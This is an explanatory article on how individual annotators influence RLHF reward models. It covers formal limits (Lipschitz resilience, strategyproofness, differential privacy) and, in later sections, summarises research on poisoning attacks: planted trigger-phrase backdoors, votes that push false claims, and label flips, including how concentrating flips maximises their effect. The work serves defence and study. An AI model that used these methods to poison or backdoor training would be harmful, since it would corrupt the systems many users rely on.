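# Limiting any single annotator's influence on a learned reward model

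## How one annotator's judgements enter a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts, as a numerical score, how much people will like an AI system's response to a request. Developers fit it to people's judgements of earlier responses, then train the AI system to give responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It accounts for much of how chatbots such as ChatGPT respond to users.

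Annotators supply the judgements used to train a reward model. A project may have forty annotators or several thousand, and some do far more of the work than others. An annotator who submits a great many judgements, answers dishonestly or has unusual tastes can shift the model's scores, and so change the behaviour of a system that millions of people use. Limiting a single annotator's influence means training the reward model so that no one annotator can shift its scores very far. Methods for doing this come from research on corrupted training data, fair ways of combining preferences, and privacy, which have mostly developed separately.

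### Where the comparisons come from

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two candidate replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. For a second dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Because the workers also wrote the prompts, each of them decided which subjects their judgements would cover.

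For OpenAI's InstructGPT project, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt produced from 6 comparisons, for four responses, to 36, for nine.

Projects also differ in what they ask annotators to judge by. The InstructGPT contractors worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) at Meta told annotators to rely solely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. An annotator who disagrees with everyone else may therefore be making mistakes if the instructions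 are detailed, but may be doing exactly what the researchers asked under Meta's instructions.

Ordinary users supply comparisons too. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) calls this feature comparison mode. Users know what they wanted from their own question, while a hired annotator has to guess. But users have no particular reason to answer carefully, and the usual checks on hired annotators, such as inserting questions with known answers, do not work when the user chooses the questions. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are an older form of user feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents ChatGPT's buttons as of May 2023 and reports that OpenAI had used feedback about non-factual answers, together with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models for GPT-4.

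### Fitting the reward model

Fitting requires an assumption that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, according to which the log-odds that a person prefers one response to another equal the difference between the two rewards. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

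A reward difference of zero means that people choose each response half the time, and a difference of 0.85 means that they choose the first about 70% of the time. Adding a constant to every reward changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. If y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l the one they rejected, the quantity to minimize is

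loss = − Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

with the sum running over all comparisons in the dataset. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, set out this standard form. They also describe how developers typically build the reward model: they take a language model and attach one extra layer at the end, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single score. That construction is the reason why theoretical work so often studies a linear reward,

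r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

in which φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the response (its features) and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. If the developers froze the language model and trained only the last layer, the linear form would be exact, apart from a constant. In practice they usually adjust the language model as well, so the features themselves move during training and results about the linear case carry over only approximately.

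### From the reward model to the policy

The AI system in training is known as the policy, and at this stage the reward model stands in for the annotators. In the InstructGPT project the policy received a prompt and wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. What the policy maximized was the reward minus a penalty,

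r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, π₀ is the same probability for the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets how heavily drifting away from that model counts. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02.

The contractors' rankings covered 33,207 training prompts. PPO then ran for 256,000 episodes of one prompt and one response each, using prompts with no human labels and relying on the reward model to score every response. A bias that an annotator introduces into the scores therefore affects every episode where it is relevant. Bai and colleagues retrained roughly once a week for about five weeks, collecting fresh comparisons on the newest models' replies each time, so earlier judgements also helped determine which replies later annotators compared.

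Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by replacing r(x, y) in the loss above with β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). The loss is still a sum over comparisons, so the weighting problem described next also arises in DPO. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, applied standard DPO to preferences pooled from many users.

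### The loss counts comparisons and ignores who made them

The loss does not depend on who made each comparison. Annotator j contributes n_j terms to the sum, and the loss does not divide their total by n_j, so someone with 200 comparisons has ten times as many terms as someone with 20. Bai and colleagues say they treated all comparisons as "binary and of equal weight". Their interface also recorded how strongly a worker preferred one reply, but they used this only to drop the weakest preferences.

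In the linear case, let d = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) be the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected response. During training, each comparison moves θ in the direction of d, with a weight of 1 − σ(θ · d), which always lies between 0 and 1. The weight is small when the model already predicts the annotator's choice and close to 1 when the model confidently predicts the opposite. An annotator who submits n_j comparisons contributes n_j of these updates. The updates from an annotator who agrees with the majority therefore shrink as training goes on, while those from a persistent dissenter stay large, and their combined effect grows with the number of comparisons the dissenter submits.

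For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the comparisons drawn from one prompt instead of summing it, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent. A ranking of nine responses therefore carries no more weight than a ranking of four, but a contractor who ranks twice as many prompts still has twice the weight. The researchers accepted at most 200 prompts from any one customer to keep the prompts varied, but they describe no such limit for the contractors who ranked the responses.

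### How unevenly people share the labelling

There is only patchy documentation of how much the number of judgements varies from one annotator to another. The InstructGPT project, published in March 2022, hired about 40 contractors. If all of them had shared the ranking equally, each would have handled some 830 training prompts. Most comparisons had only one labeller, so nobody could outvote an odd judgement. To test how much the reward model depended on whose labels it saw, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the pool, but because the test left out whole groups, it is weak evidence about how much influence one very prolific person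 could have.

Anthropic's data, described by Bai and colleagues in April 2022, is the clearest case of concentration. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, so the researchers vetted only the most prolific workers. The pool changed afterwards, so the figure describes an early phase and not necessarily the finished dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. The researchers judged workers by the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. They later found that workers and Anthropic researchers agreed on only about 63% of choices.

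Researchers can also design data collection to avoid the imbalance. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each of 1,500 participants for six conversations. They collected 8,011 in November and December 2023. Some participants lost count or had technical problems, so the team released a balanced subset to correct for the resulting imbalance.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger, and its comparisons are spread less evenly across annotators. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in two waves between April and October 2025. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, but some completed far more, and the busiest completed 249 conversations. Each conversation contained two to four comparisons, so that person supplied at most about 1,000, less than 0.5 per cent of the total.

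An annotator's share of a dataset can be measured only if the dataset records who made each judgement. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets in which several identifiable people judged the same items and found few. HelpSteer2, which is widely used, was released without annotator identities, so its users cannot measure or limit any one person's share. MultiPref was suitable. It has 10,461 comparisons with four judgements on each, from a pool that *ResponseRank* (2025) puts at 227 people. Even the two experts assigned to the same MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time. When disagreement is this common, a dataset with one judgement per item depends a good deal on who was assigned each item.

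### A running example

A small example makes the arithmetic concrete, and the methods in later sections can all be tried on it. Suppose that every comparison sets a response in style A against one in style B, so that the reward model has a single thing to learn: the reward gap g, meaning the reward of A minus the reward of B. Nine annotators give 20 comparisons each and prefer A 70% of the time. Together they make 180 comparisons, with 126 for A and 54 for B. The loss is

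− 126 log σ(g) − 54 log σ(−g),

and it is smallest when σ(g) equals the observed share, 126/180 = 0.7. The fitted gap is therefore ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85.

Now a tenth annotator submits 180 comparisons and chooses B every time. A's share of the pooled data falls to 126/360 = 0.35, and the gap becomes negative, at ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62. A policy trained on these scores would move towards style B, which nine of the ten annotators like less.

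More generally, if the tenth annotator submits m comparisons, all for B, the gap is ln( 126 / (54 + m) ).

| Comparisons from the tenth annotator, all for B | Share preferring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | +0.85 |
| 20 | 63% | +0.53 |
| 72 | 50% | 0 |
| 180 | 35% | −0.62 |
| 1,000 | 11% | −2.12 |

If the dissenting tenth annotator labels 20 comparisons, the same number as everyone else, the gap narrows but stays positive. It turns negative after 72 comparisons and keeps falling, without a lower bound, as the annotator labels more. Consistency matters as well as volume. If the tenth annotator had been careless and picked at random 180 times, A would still have received 60% of the choices and the gap would have been +0.41.

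The tenth annotator in the example does nine times as much as each of the others. This is close to the ratio in Community Alignment, where the busiest annotator completed between nine and ten times the median number of conversations. The example is less realistic in having one annotator supply half of all the data, which none of the datasets above comes near. But a reward model learns about many features at once, and a given feature may appear in only a small part of the data, perhaps in one language or on one specialist subject. The weight on that feature depends on the few people whose comparisons involve it, and one of them could plausibly supply half of those comparisons.

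## What it means to bound an annotator's influence

Developers have three reasons to limit one annotator's influence, and each has its own formal guarantee. The first is poisoning, in which someone supplies data chosen to make the trained model behave as they want. Lipschitz resilience addresses this by limiting how far one annotator can push the scores. The second is giving annotators an equal say, which calls for strategyproofness, so that people can't get more by exaggerating than by answering honestly. The third is keeping a promise of confidentiality. Annotator-level differential privacy limits how much an outsider could work out about one person's answers from the finished model. Some of these guarantees lead to others, usually with added noise, but a training method can also satisfy one perfectly and fail the other two.

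### Limiting how far the scores move

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, defined Lipschitz resilience for platforms on which each voter scores a few items out of a very large number. Write V_a(D) for the final score of item a when the voters' inputs are D, and D₋ⱼ for the same inputs without anything from voter j. The scoring rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if

|V_a(D) − V_a(D₋ⱼ)| ≤ L

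for every item a, every voter j and every possible D. For a reward model, the items are responses and the voters are annotators. The developers choose L, which has the same units as the reward. If an annotator changes their answers instead of withdrawing them, the scores can move by up to 2L, because a change amounts to one removal and one addition.

The condition is demanding because it must hold for every possible D. An ordinary average fails because a single voter can move it anywhere by reporting an extreme enough number. The median also fails. In Allouah and colleagues' example, half of the voters report 0 and half report 2L, and the median is 0 if ties go to the value nearest zero. Adding one more voter who reports 2L moves the median to 2L. The same construction works for any L.

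The pooled reward model in the running example also fails, because the tenth annotator can lower the gap without limit by labelling more. A cap of 20 comparisons per person would not fix this. Suppose the other nine annotators chose A in all 180 of their comparisons. A larger gap would then always fit better, so the fitted gap would be infinite. If the tenth annotator adds 20 comparisons for B, the gap drops to ln(180/20) = 2.2, so one person has moved it by an infinite amount.

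Robust statistics usually offers a different guarantee, that the result stays close to what clean data would have produced as long as no more than a certain fraction of the data is corrupt. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes several RLHF methods of this type. In one of them, the attacker may alter both the responses and the judgements in the corrupt samples, and in the others the attacker may only flip judgements. In all of these methods, the fraction is of samples, not annotators. The tenth annotator in the running example is one person in ten but supplies half of the comparisons, so a method that tolerates corruption in a fifth of the comparisons gives no protection here.

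Counting people instead of samples helps only partly. Allouah and colleagues point out that when each person judges very few items, most or even all of the voters on a particular item may be malicious. Lipschitz resilience doesn't require an honest majority. It is a weaker guarantee in another way, though, because it limits only how much the scores can move and doesn't ensure that they were good to begin with.

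### Limiting what a lie can gain

Strategyproofness concerns incentives. In the version that Kleine Buening and colleagues use for RLHF, each annotator i has a reward function of their own, and their utility U_i is the average reward, by that function, of what the trained policy does. The researchers fix the comparisons in advance, so the annotator controls only the answers. An honest annotator answers with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that follow from their own reward function. A dishonest one picks some other reward function and answers as if it were theirs. The training method is strategyproof if

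E[ U_i when i is honest ] ≥ E[ U_i when i is dishonest ]

for every annotator, every false reward function and every possible dataset from the other annotators. It is approximately strategyproof, with slack η, if dishonesty can raise an annotator's expected utility by at most η.

Pooled training is not strategyproof. Suppose the tenth annotator gives only 20 comparisons and prefers B 60% of the time. Honest answers would bring the totals to 134 for A and 66 for B, and the gap to +0.71. If the annotator chose B every time, the gap would fall to +0.53 and the policy would use style B more often. An annotator who answers honestly therefore has less say than one with the same tastes who exaggerates, which is why people who care about equal say also care about strategyproofness.

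The definition does not account for how many comparisons each annotator answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that everyone answers the same number. Without that assumption, strategyproofness would still stop an annotator with 180 comparisons from gaining by lying, but that annotator could have nine times the influence of everyone else by answering truthfully.

### Limiting what the model reveals

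Differential privacy applies to training methods that involve some randomness. Let M(D) be the random result of training on D. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define the annotator-level version, which they call user-level, as follows. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in what one annotator contributed, and for any set O of possible results,

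Pr[ M(D) ∈ O ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ O ] + δ.

If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that had a 50% chance has at most a 55.3% chance after one annotator changes all of their answers. Someone who sees the finished model can therefore learn very little about what that annotator said. Some authors compare datasets with and without an annotator, while others compare datasets in which the annotator's data differ. When δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for removing an annotator's data implies a guarantee of at most 2ε for replacing it.

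Zhang, Lei and colleagues mostly use a narrower version in which only the annotator's answers may differ between D and D′, arguing that prompts usually come from public collections. This version would not suit projects like Anthropic's, where crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, because a prompt can reveal more about a person than their choice between two replies.

Earlier work on private RLHF mostly protected single comparisons. This is equivalent to protecting each annotator only if everyone contributes exactly one comparison. The guarantee for each person weakens as they contribute more, because the ε's add up. At ε = 0.1 per comparison, someone with 20 comparisons has a total ε of 2, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to 7.4. For someone with 180 comparisons, the total is 18 and the factor is about 66 million, so in practice that person has no protection. The guarantee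 is therefore weakest for the most prolific annotators, whose influence is the main worry.

### Force over curvature

A single lemma underlies many of the methods that achieve these guarantees. Let F(θ) be the training objective without annotator j, including any penalty on large weights, and let h(θ) be the sum of annotator j's terms. Two quantities matter. The first is the curvature of F, meaning how quickly its slope changes. F is λ-strongly convex if, for any two points a and b,

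(∇F(a) − ∇F(b)) · (a − b) ≥ λ ‖a − b‖².

Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to a convex loss makes the loss λ-strongly convex. Let h be the annotator's term in the loss. The annotator's force G is an upper limit on the length of ∇h(θ) at any θ. The lemma is that removing the annotator moves the optimum by at most G/λ.

For the proof, let a be the optimum with the annotator and b the optimum without. Slopes vanish at an optimum, so ∇F(b) = 0 and ∇F(a) = −∇h(a). Substituting these into the inequality above gives

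λ ‖a − b‖² ≤ −∇h(a) · (a − b) ≤ G ‖a − b‖,

and dividing by λ‖a − b‖ finishes the argument.

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved the lemma this way to bound how much one person's record can change a classifier. *Robust Sparse Voting* uses the same reasoning for a regularized median, whose objective has kinks where the slope is undefined. *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2023) gives a proof that uses slopes only at the two optima and otherwise compares the values of the objectives. A λ-strongly convex function rises by at least (λ/2)‖a − b‖² from its minimum to any point at distance ‖a − b‖. F therefore rises by at least this much from its minimum b to a, and F + h does the same from its minimum a to b. Adding the two inequalities gives λ‖a − b‖² ≤ h(b) − h(a). If h never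 changes faster than G, the right-hand side is at most G‖a − b‖.

In a linear reward model, a comparison with feature difference d contributes a gradient of norm less than ‖d‖. If every response's feature vector has length at most 1, then ‖d‖ is at most 2, and the gradient from an annotator with n_j comparisons has norm at most 2n_j. Moving the weights by G/λ changes each score by at most G/λ, so the reward model is Lipschitz resilient with L = G/λ. The lemma does not apply when developers also retrain the underlying language model, because the objective is then no longer convex.

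The running example has only one weight, the gap g, and the gradient of each comparison's loss with respect to g has magnitude less than 1. Suppose the developers add a penalty of 10g², so that λ = 20.

| Comparisons from the tenth annotator, all for B | Reward gap | Change caused by the tenth annotator | Limit from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | – | – |
| 20 | +0.37 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 180 | −0.50 | 1.06 | 9 |

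The limits are loose. Near the fitted gap, the other nine annotators' comparisons add about 42 to the curvature, on top of the penalty's 20. But that contribution shrinks toward zero when the gap is large, so a guarantee for every possible dataset can rely only on the penalty. The penalty's drawback is that it weakens the effect of everyone's preferences. The table shows that it shrinks the gap from 0.85 to 0.56 even without the tenth annotator.

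The lemma also connects limiting poisoning with giving people an equal say. In *Solidago* (2024), Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues describe the scoring system behind Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, and cite a fairness principle of "one person, one unit force" as their inspiration. Giving everyone the same maximum force sets the same limit on how far each person can move the result.

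### From resilience to privacy

Lipschitz resilience alone does not guarantee differential privacy. If a deterministic method gives different results on D and D′, some result has probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on the other, so no finite ε satisfies the definition with δ = 0. For example, Hoang and colleagues built Tournesol from Lipschitz-resilient parts, but they note that its displayed scores are not differentially private.

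Adding the right amount of noise closes the distance. Laplace noise of scale b takes the value z with a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b). Suppose that removing an annotator changes a score from s to s′, with |s − s′| ≤ L, and that the developers publish the score plus Laplace noise of scale L/ε. The density of publishing any particular number t then changes by a factor of

e^( (|t − s′| − |t − s|) · ε/L ) ≤ e^( |s − s′| · ε/L ) ≤ e^ε,

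so the published score is ε-differentially private with respect to removing an annotator.

When there are few annotators, the noise can easily be larger than the result. With the penalty above and 20 comparisons per person, L = 1, so a guarantee of ε = 1 requires noise of scale 1. The nine annotators' gap is only +0.56, so the published gap, with noise added, would be negative about 28% of the time.

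This calculation covers one published number. Allouah and colleagues add independent noise of scale L/ε to every item's score and state that the whole list is ε-differentially private. But one voter might move all K scores by L at once, in which case the K factors of e^ε multiply to e^(Kε). The lecture notes *Introduction to Differential Privacy* give the usual rule for publishing several numbers, which is to scale the noise to the sum of all the changes, here up to K·L. A reward model has to score an unlimited number of responses, so adding noise to each score is impractical. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead add noise once, to the weights, in proportion to the lemma's bound. Every score later computed from the noisy weights has the same protection.

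Differential privacy does not guarantee that one annotator can change the published gap by only a small amount. A method that always publishes a gap of either +100 or −100, and lets each annotator's answers shift the odds very slightly, can satisfy differential privacy with a small ε. But if an annotator's answers do change the result, the gap moves by 200.

### From privacy to honest reporting

McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), noticed that differential privacy also weakens the incentive to lie: people who can barely affect the result can gain little by misreporting. The argument is short. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, restate differential privacy, with δ = 0, as a condition on averages. If one person's data change, the expected value of any non-negative quantity that depends on the result grows by a factor of at most e^ε.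 Take that quantity to be an annotator's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be its expected value if they are honest and q its expected value if they lie. Then q ≤ e^ε · p, and therefore

q − p ≤ (e^ε − 1) · p ≤ e^ε − 1.

For ε = 0.1 and utilities from 0 to 1, an annotator can gain at most 0.105 by lying. Nissim and Xiao show in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* that this limit doubles if utilities run from −1 to 1. Here ε must bound the effect of replacing an annotator's answers, because a liar replaces honest answers with false ones.

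At ε = 1 the limit is 1.72, which is useless because nobody can gain more than 1 on this scale. The lecture notes *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) start from p ≥ e^(−ε) · q instead, which limits the gain to at most 1 − e^(−ε). This limit is always less than ε, and at ε = 1 it is 0.63. A large ε still gives almost no protection, since the limit at ε = 5 is 0.993.

The result also holds for utilities that depend on both the policy and the reward model, as long as the developers do not use the comparisons again when they train the policy. Lipschitz resilience without noise does not provide this guarantee. Suppose the policy always uses whichever style has the higher reward, and A's reward is 0.01 higher than B's. An annotator who can lower that difference by just 0.02 can switch the policy from always using A to always using B.

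Differential privacy also handles repeated training better than exact strategyproofness does. Pai and Roth note that two strategyproof procedures can combine into one that is not strategyproof, whereas two ε-differentially private procedures are together 2ε-differentially private. A team that retrains five times on the same annotators' data, with ε = 0.1 each time, has a total ε of 0.5.

Pai and Roth also discuss a drawback. If no annotator's answers matter much, then honest answers are nearly optimal for the annotator, but so are all other answers, including careless ones. Differential privacy therefore removes most of the reason to lie but gives annotators no reason to take care, and users who judge two chatbot responses in passing already had little reason to be careful.

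### Colluding annotators

Several annotators may work together, or one person may control several accounts. Under Lipschitz resilience, removing one colluder moves each score by at most L, so removing F colluders moves it by at most F·L. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, each removal can change probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so F removals can change them by a factor of at most e^(Fε), and the general limit on the gain from misreporting becomes e^(Fε) − 1. The table uses L = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and the tighter formula for the gain.

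| Colluders F | Largest change in a score, F·L | Largest change in a probability, e^(Fε) | Largest gain from lying, 1 − e^(−Fε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | ×1.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | ×1.65 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.0 | ×2.72 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 5.0 | ×148 | 0.99 |

Ten colluders could therefore erase the original gap of 0.85, even though each can move it by only 0.1. The limits weaken gradually rather than failing suddenly at a threshold, but they depend on how well the developers know who is behind each account. Tournesol deals with fake accounts separately, by giving more weight to people whose email domains it trusts or whom other users have vouched for.

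Exact strategyproofness, by contrast, generally does not protect against collusion, as Pai and Roth point out. Its definition covers only the case where one annotator changes their answers while everyone else's stay the same.

### Strategyproof rules that give one annotator everything

In a dictatorship, the developers build the policy that one annotator likes best and ignore everyone else. This is strategyproof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's answers make any difference. If the dictator is the tenth annotator, the policy always uses style B, although the other nine prefer A. Removing this one person can change the result completely, so the method is neither Lipschitz resilient nor differentially private. Kleine Buening and colleagues use dictatorships of this kind to prove an impossibility theorem about strategyproof RLHF.

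Choosing the dictator by lottery makes the method fairer in one sense, because each of N annotators has a 1/N chance of being chosen. Honesty is still the best strategy, since an annotator's answers matter only if that annotator is chosen. But the chosen annotator still decides everything. In the running example, there is a 0.9 probability that the policy always uses style A and a 0.1 probability that it always uses style B.

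The lottery also shows why δ matters. With δ = 0, it fails the privacy definition for every ε, because the probability of getting a policy that always uses B is 0.1 if the tenth annotator takes part and 0 if an annotator who prefers A replaces them. But changing one annotator's data affects the outcome only if the lottery picks that annotator, so the lottery satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. For the 3,603 annotators in Community Alignment, that δ would be about 0.0003. Even a δ this small allows a method that lets one person determine the whole policy and reveals their favourite to anyone who uses it. To rule out such methods, δ has to be much smaller than 1/N.

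## What one annotator can do to undefended training

Ordinary preference training has none of these guarantees. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how far one chatbot user could exploit this. The simulated user could influence training only by writing prompts and voting responses up or down. In one test, the user tried to make the model describe an invented animal as real.

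A user in this position can reinforce only what the model already produces. The attack therefore uses prompts that make the model sometimes give the true answer and sometimes the false one, and the user votes for the false ones. The researchers mixed 200 of these votes with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr-7B on them using KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single up or down votes instead of comparisons.

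Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of two-option questions about the animal. After training, this rose to 51%, or to 65% if the user's prompts had also included the question the attack targeted. Guessing would give 50%, so the weaker attack removed the model's preference for the truth without clearly reversing it. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The other targets were false financial news and insecure code. An unpoisoned model chose the false news 34% of the time, and adding 100 poisoned votes to about 10,000 ordinary ones raised this to 73%. After 200 poisoned votes among 2,000, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks.

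Open-ended answers about the animal and the news were much harder to change. In datasets of up to 5,000 votes, the attack had no effect on them even with 40% of the votes poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 votes were poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it already does, such as writing careless code, is easier than overriding what it has learned about the world.

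The attack was also much weaker under DPO. The researchers call the DPO results comparable to the KTO ones, but they report only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) points to a possible reason. After DPO training with 10% poisoned pairs, two models preferred the attacker's response in nearly all of those pairs, but they produced such responses to new prompts much less reliably. DPO widens the gap in probability between two responses, and that gap can become large while the preferred response remains unlikely.

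### Attacks on a separate reward model

None of these experiments involved a separate reward model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, attacked the full RLHF procedure with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The attacker is an annotator who, like Anthropic's crowdworkers, both writes prompts and judges responses. The attacker adds the trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. The researchers simulated this by altering part of Anthropic's dataset, using about 42,500 comparisons.

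A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with only 212 poisoned comparisons, 0.5% of the data, scored the safer response higher in 42.5% of test cases containing the trigger, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger was 74.5%, slightly better than that of a reward model trained on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have detected the poisoning.

The policy was more resistant. The backdoor carried over to it only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. Rando and Tramèr think the extra training stage helps because the policy writes new responses that the attacker cannot label. A poisoning rate of 3% was enough when the attacker concentrated on a single harmful topic, or when the reinforcement learning made two passes through the prompts. These results assume that developers reuse the annotators' prompts when they train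 the policy. If they don't, the trigger may never appear in the policy's training.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found even more resistance in a newer model with 1.7 billion parameters. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had no meaningful effect on the policy. Poisoning 2% of the refusals in the supervised fine-tuning data, the example responses that a model learns to imitate before RLHF, also did little by itself. But the attack worked when they did both. An annotator who both writes example responses and compares responses could therefore do more damage than a test of either job alone would suggest.

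Sanderson and colleagues also found that poisoning 2% of the data was enough to plant the backdoor completely under DPO. The weak DPO results in *LLM Hypnosis* came from a different kind of attack. The invented animal there had to overcome a correct answer that the model already gave, whereas a trigger phrase has no established meaning for the model to unlearn.

An attack can also work without a trigger. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed the labels on 5% of a dataset of 330,000 comparisons to make a model write longer answers, which take more computation to generate. The resulting policy wrote a longer answer than one trained on the original labels for 73% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%. *SAFER* (2025) describes a similarly selective attack on reward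 models. Reversing 0.5% to 5% of the labels made their safety judgements worse but left general chat performance intact.

*RLHFPoison* tests a worst case, so its results are weak evidence of what one annotator could do. Its attacker could search the entire dataset for the most useful labels to reverse, and 5% of that dataset is about 16,500 comparisons. The paper's "Random Flip" baseline instead reversed labels chosen at random from those that had favoured the shorter response, and the policy wrote longer answers for 57% of prompts. Despite the baseline's name, every reversal still favours the longer response.

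### Random errors and coordinated ones

Truly random errors do much less harm. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random subset. Wu measured the damage by the reward margin, which is how much higher the model scores the chosen response than the rejected one on average. Swapping 16% of comparisons halved the margin for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and swapping 33% halved it for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion.

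These percentages are far higher than the 0.5% that was enough for a backdoor. The running example shows part of the reason. Without the tenth annotator, the data are 126 choices of A and 54 of B. If some of these labels are swapped at random, the swaps affect choices of both styles and partly cancel. A coordinated attacker changes only choices of A into choices of B.

| Labels swapped, out of 180 | Reward gap, random swaps (on average) | Reward gap, all swaps from A to B |
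|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| 18 (10%) | +0.66 | +0.41 |
| 36 (20%) | +0.49 | 0 |
| 72 (40%) | +0.16 | −0.85 |
| 90 (50%) | 0 | −1.39 |

Random swaps weaken the preference for A but, on average, reverse it only if they affect more than half of the data. Coordinated swaps reverse it once they affect 20% of the data. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single annotator who misreports strategically can cause standard RLHF methods to produce a badly misaligned policy.

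Errors can also follow a pattern without anyone planning them. Wu compared two ways of swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping the clearest comparisons left the reward signal largely intact. Swapping the closest calls nearly destroyed it, and DeBERTa reversed its ranking in 40% of pairs. One would expect honest annotators to be least reliable on close calls. In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 people to justify their choices but sometimes showed them the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time.

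Random labeling errors, like the backdoor, are hard to detect from a reward model's accuracy, the usual measure of its quality. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

### How the effects of swapped labels add up

The arithmetic of the example carries over to many features. In a linear reward model, a comparison with feature difference d contributes a gradient of −(1 − σ(θ · d)) d to the loss. Swapping the label replaces d with −d, and the gradient becomes σ(θ · d) d. The change is

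σ(θ · d) d + (1 − σ(θ · d)) d = d,

which does not depend on the current weights θ. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove the corresponding result for a simplified form of DPO, where the change is βd, and note that a similar one holds for linear reward models.

Each swap therefore has a fixed and limited effect on the gradient, and the effects of several swaps simply add. How large the total can be depends on how similar the comparisons are. Let B be the length of the largest single change, and let μ be the greatest similarity between any two of them, from 0 for changes at right angles to 1 for changes along the same line. Yang and colleagues use the fact that K swaps can change the gradient by at most

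B √( K + μK(K − 1) ).

A hundred swaps have at most 10 times the effect of one if μ = 0, but can have 100 times the effect if μ = 1. An attacker who wants a large shift in the reward model should therefore concentrate on comparisons whose responses differ in the same way, such as pairs in which one response is longer.

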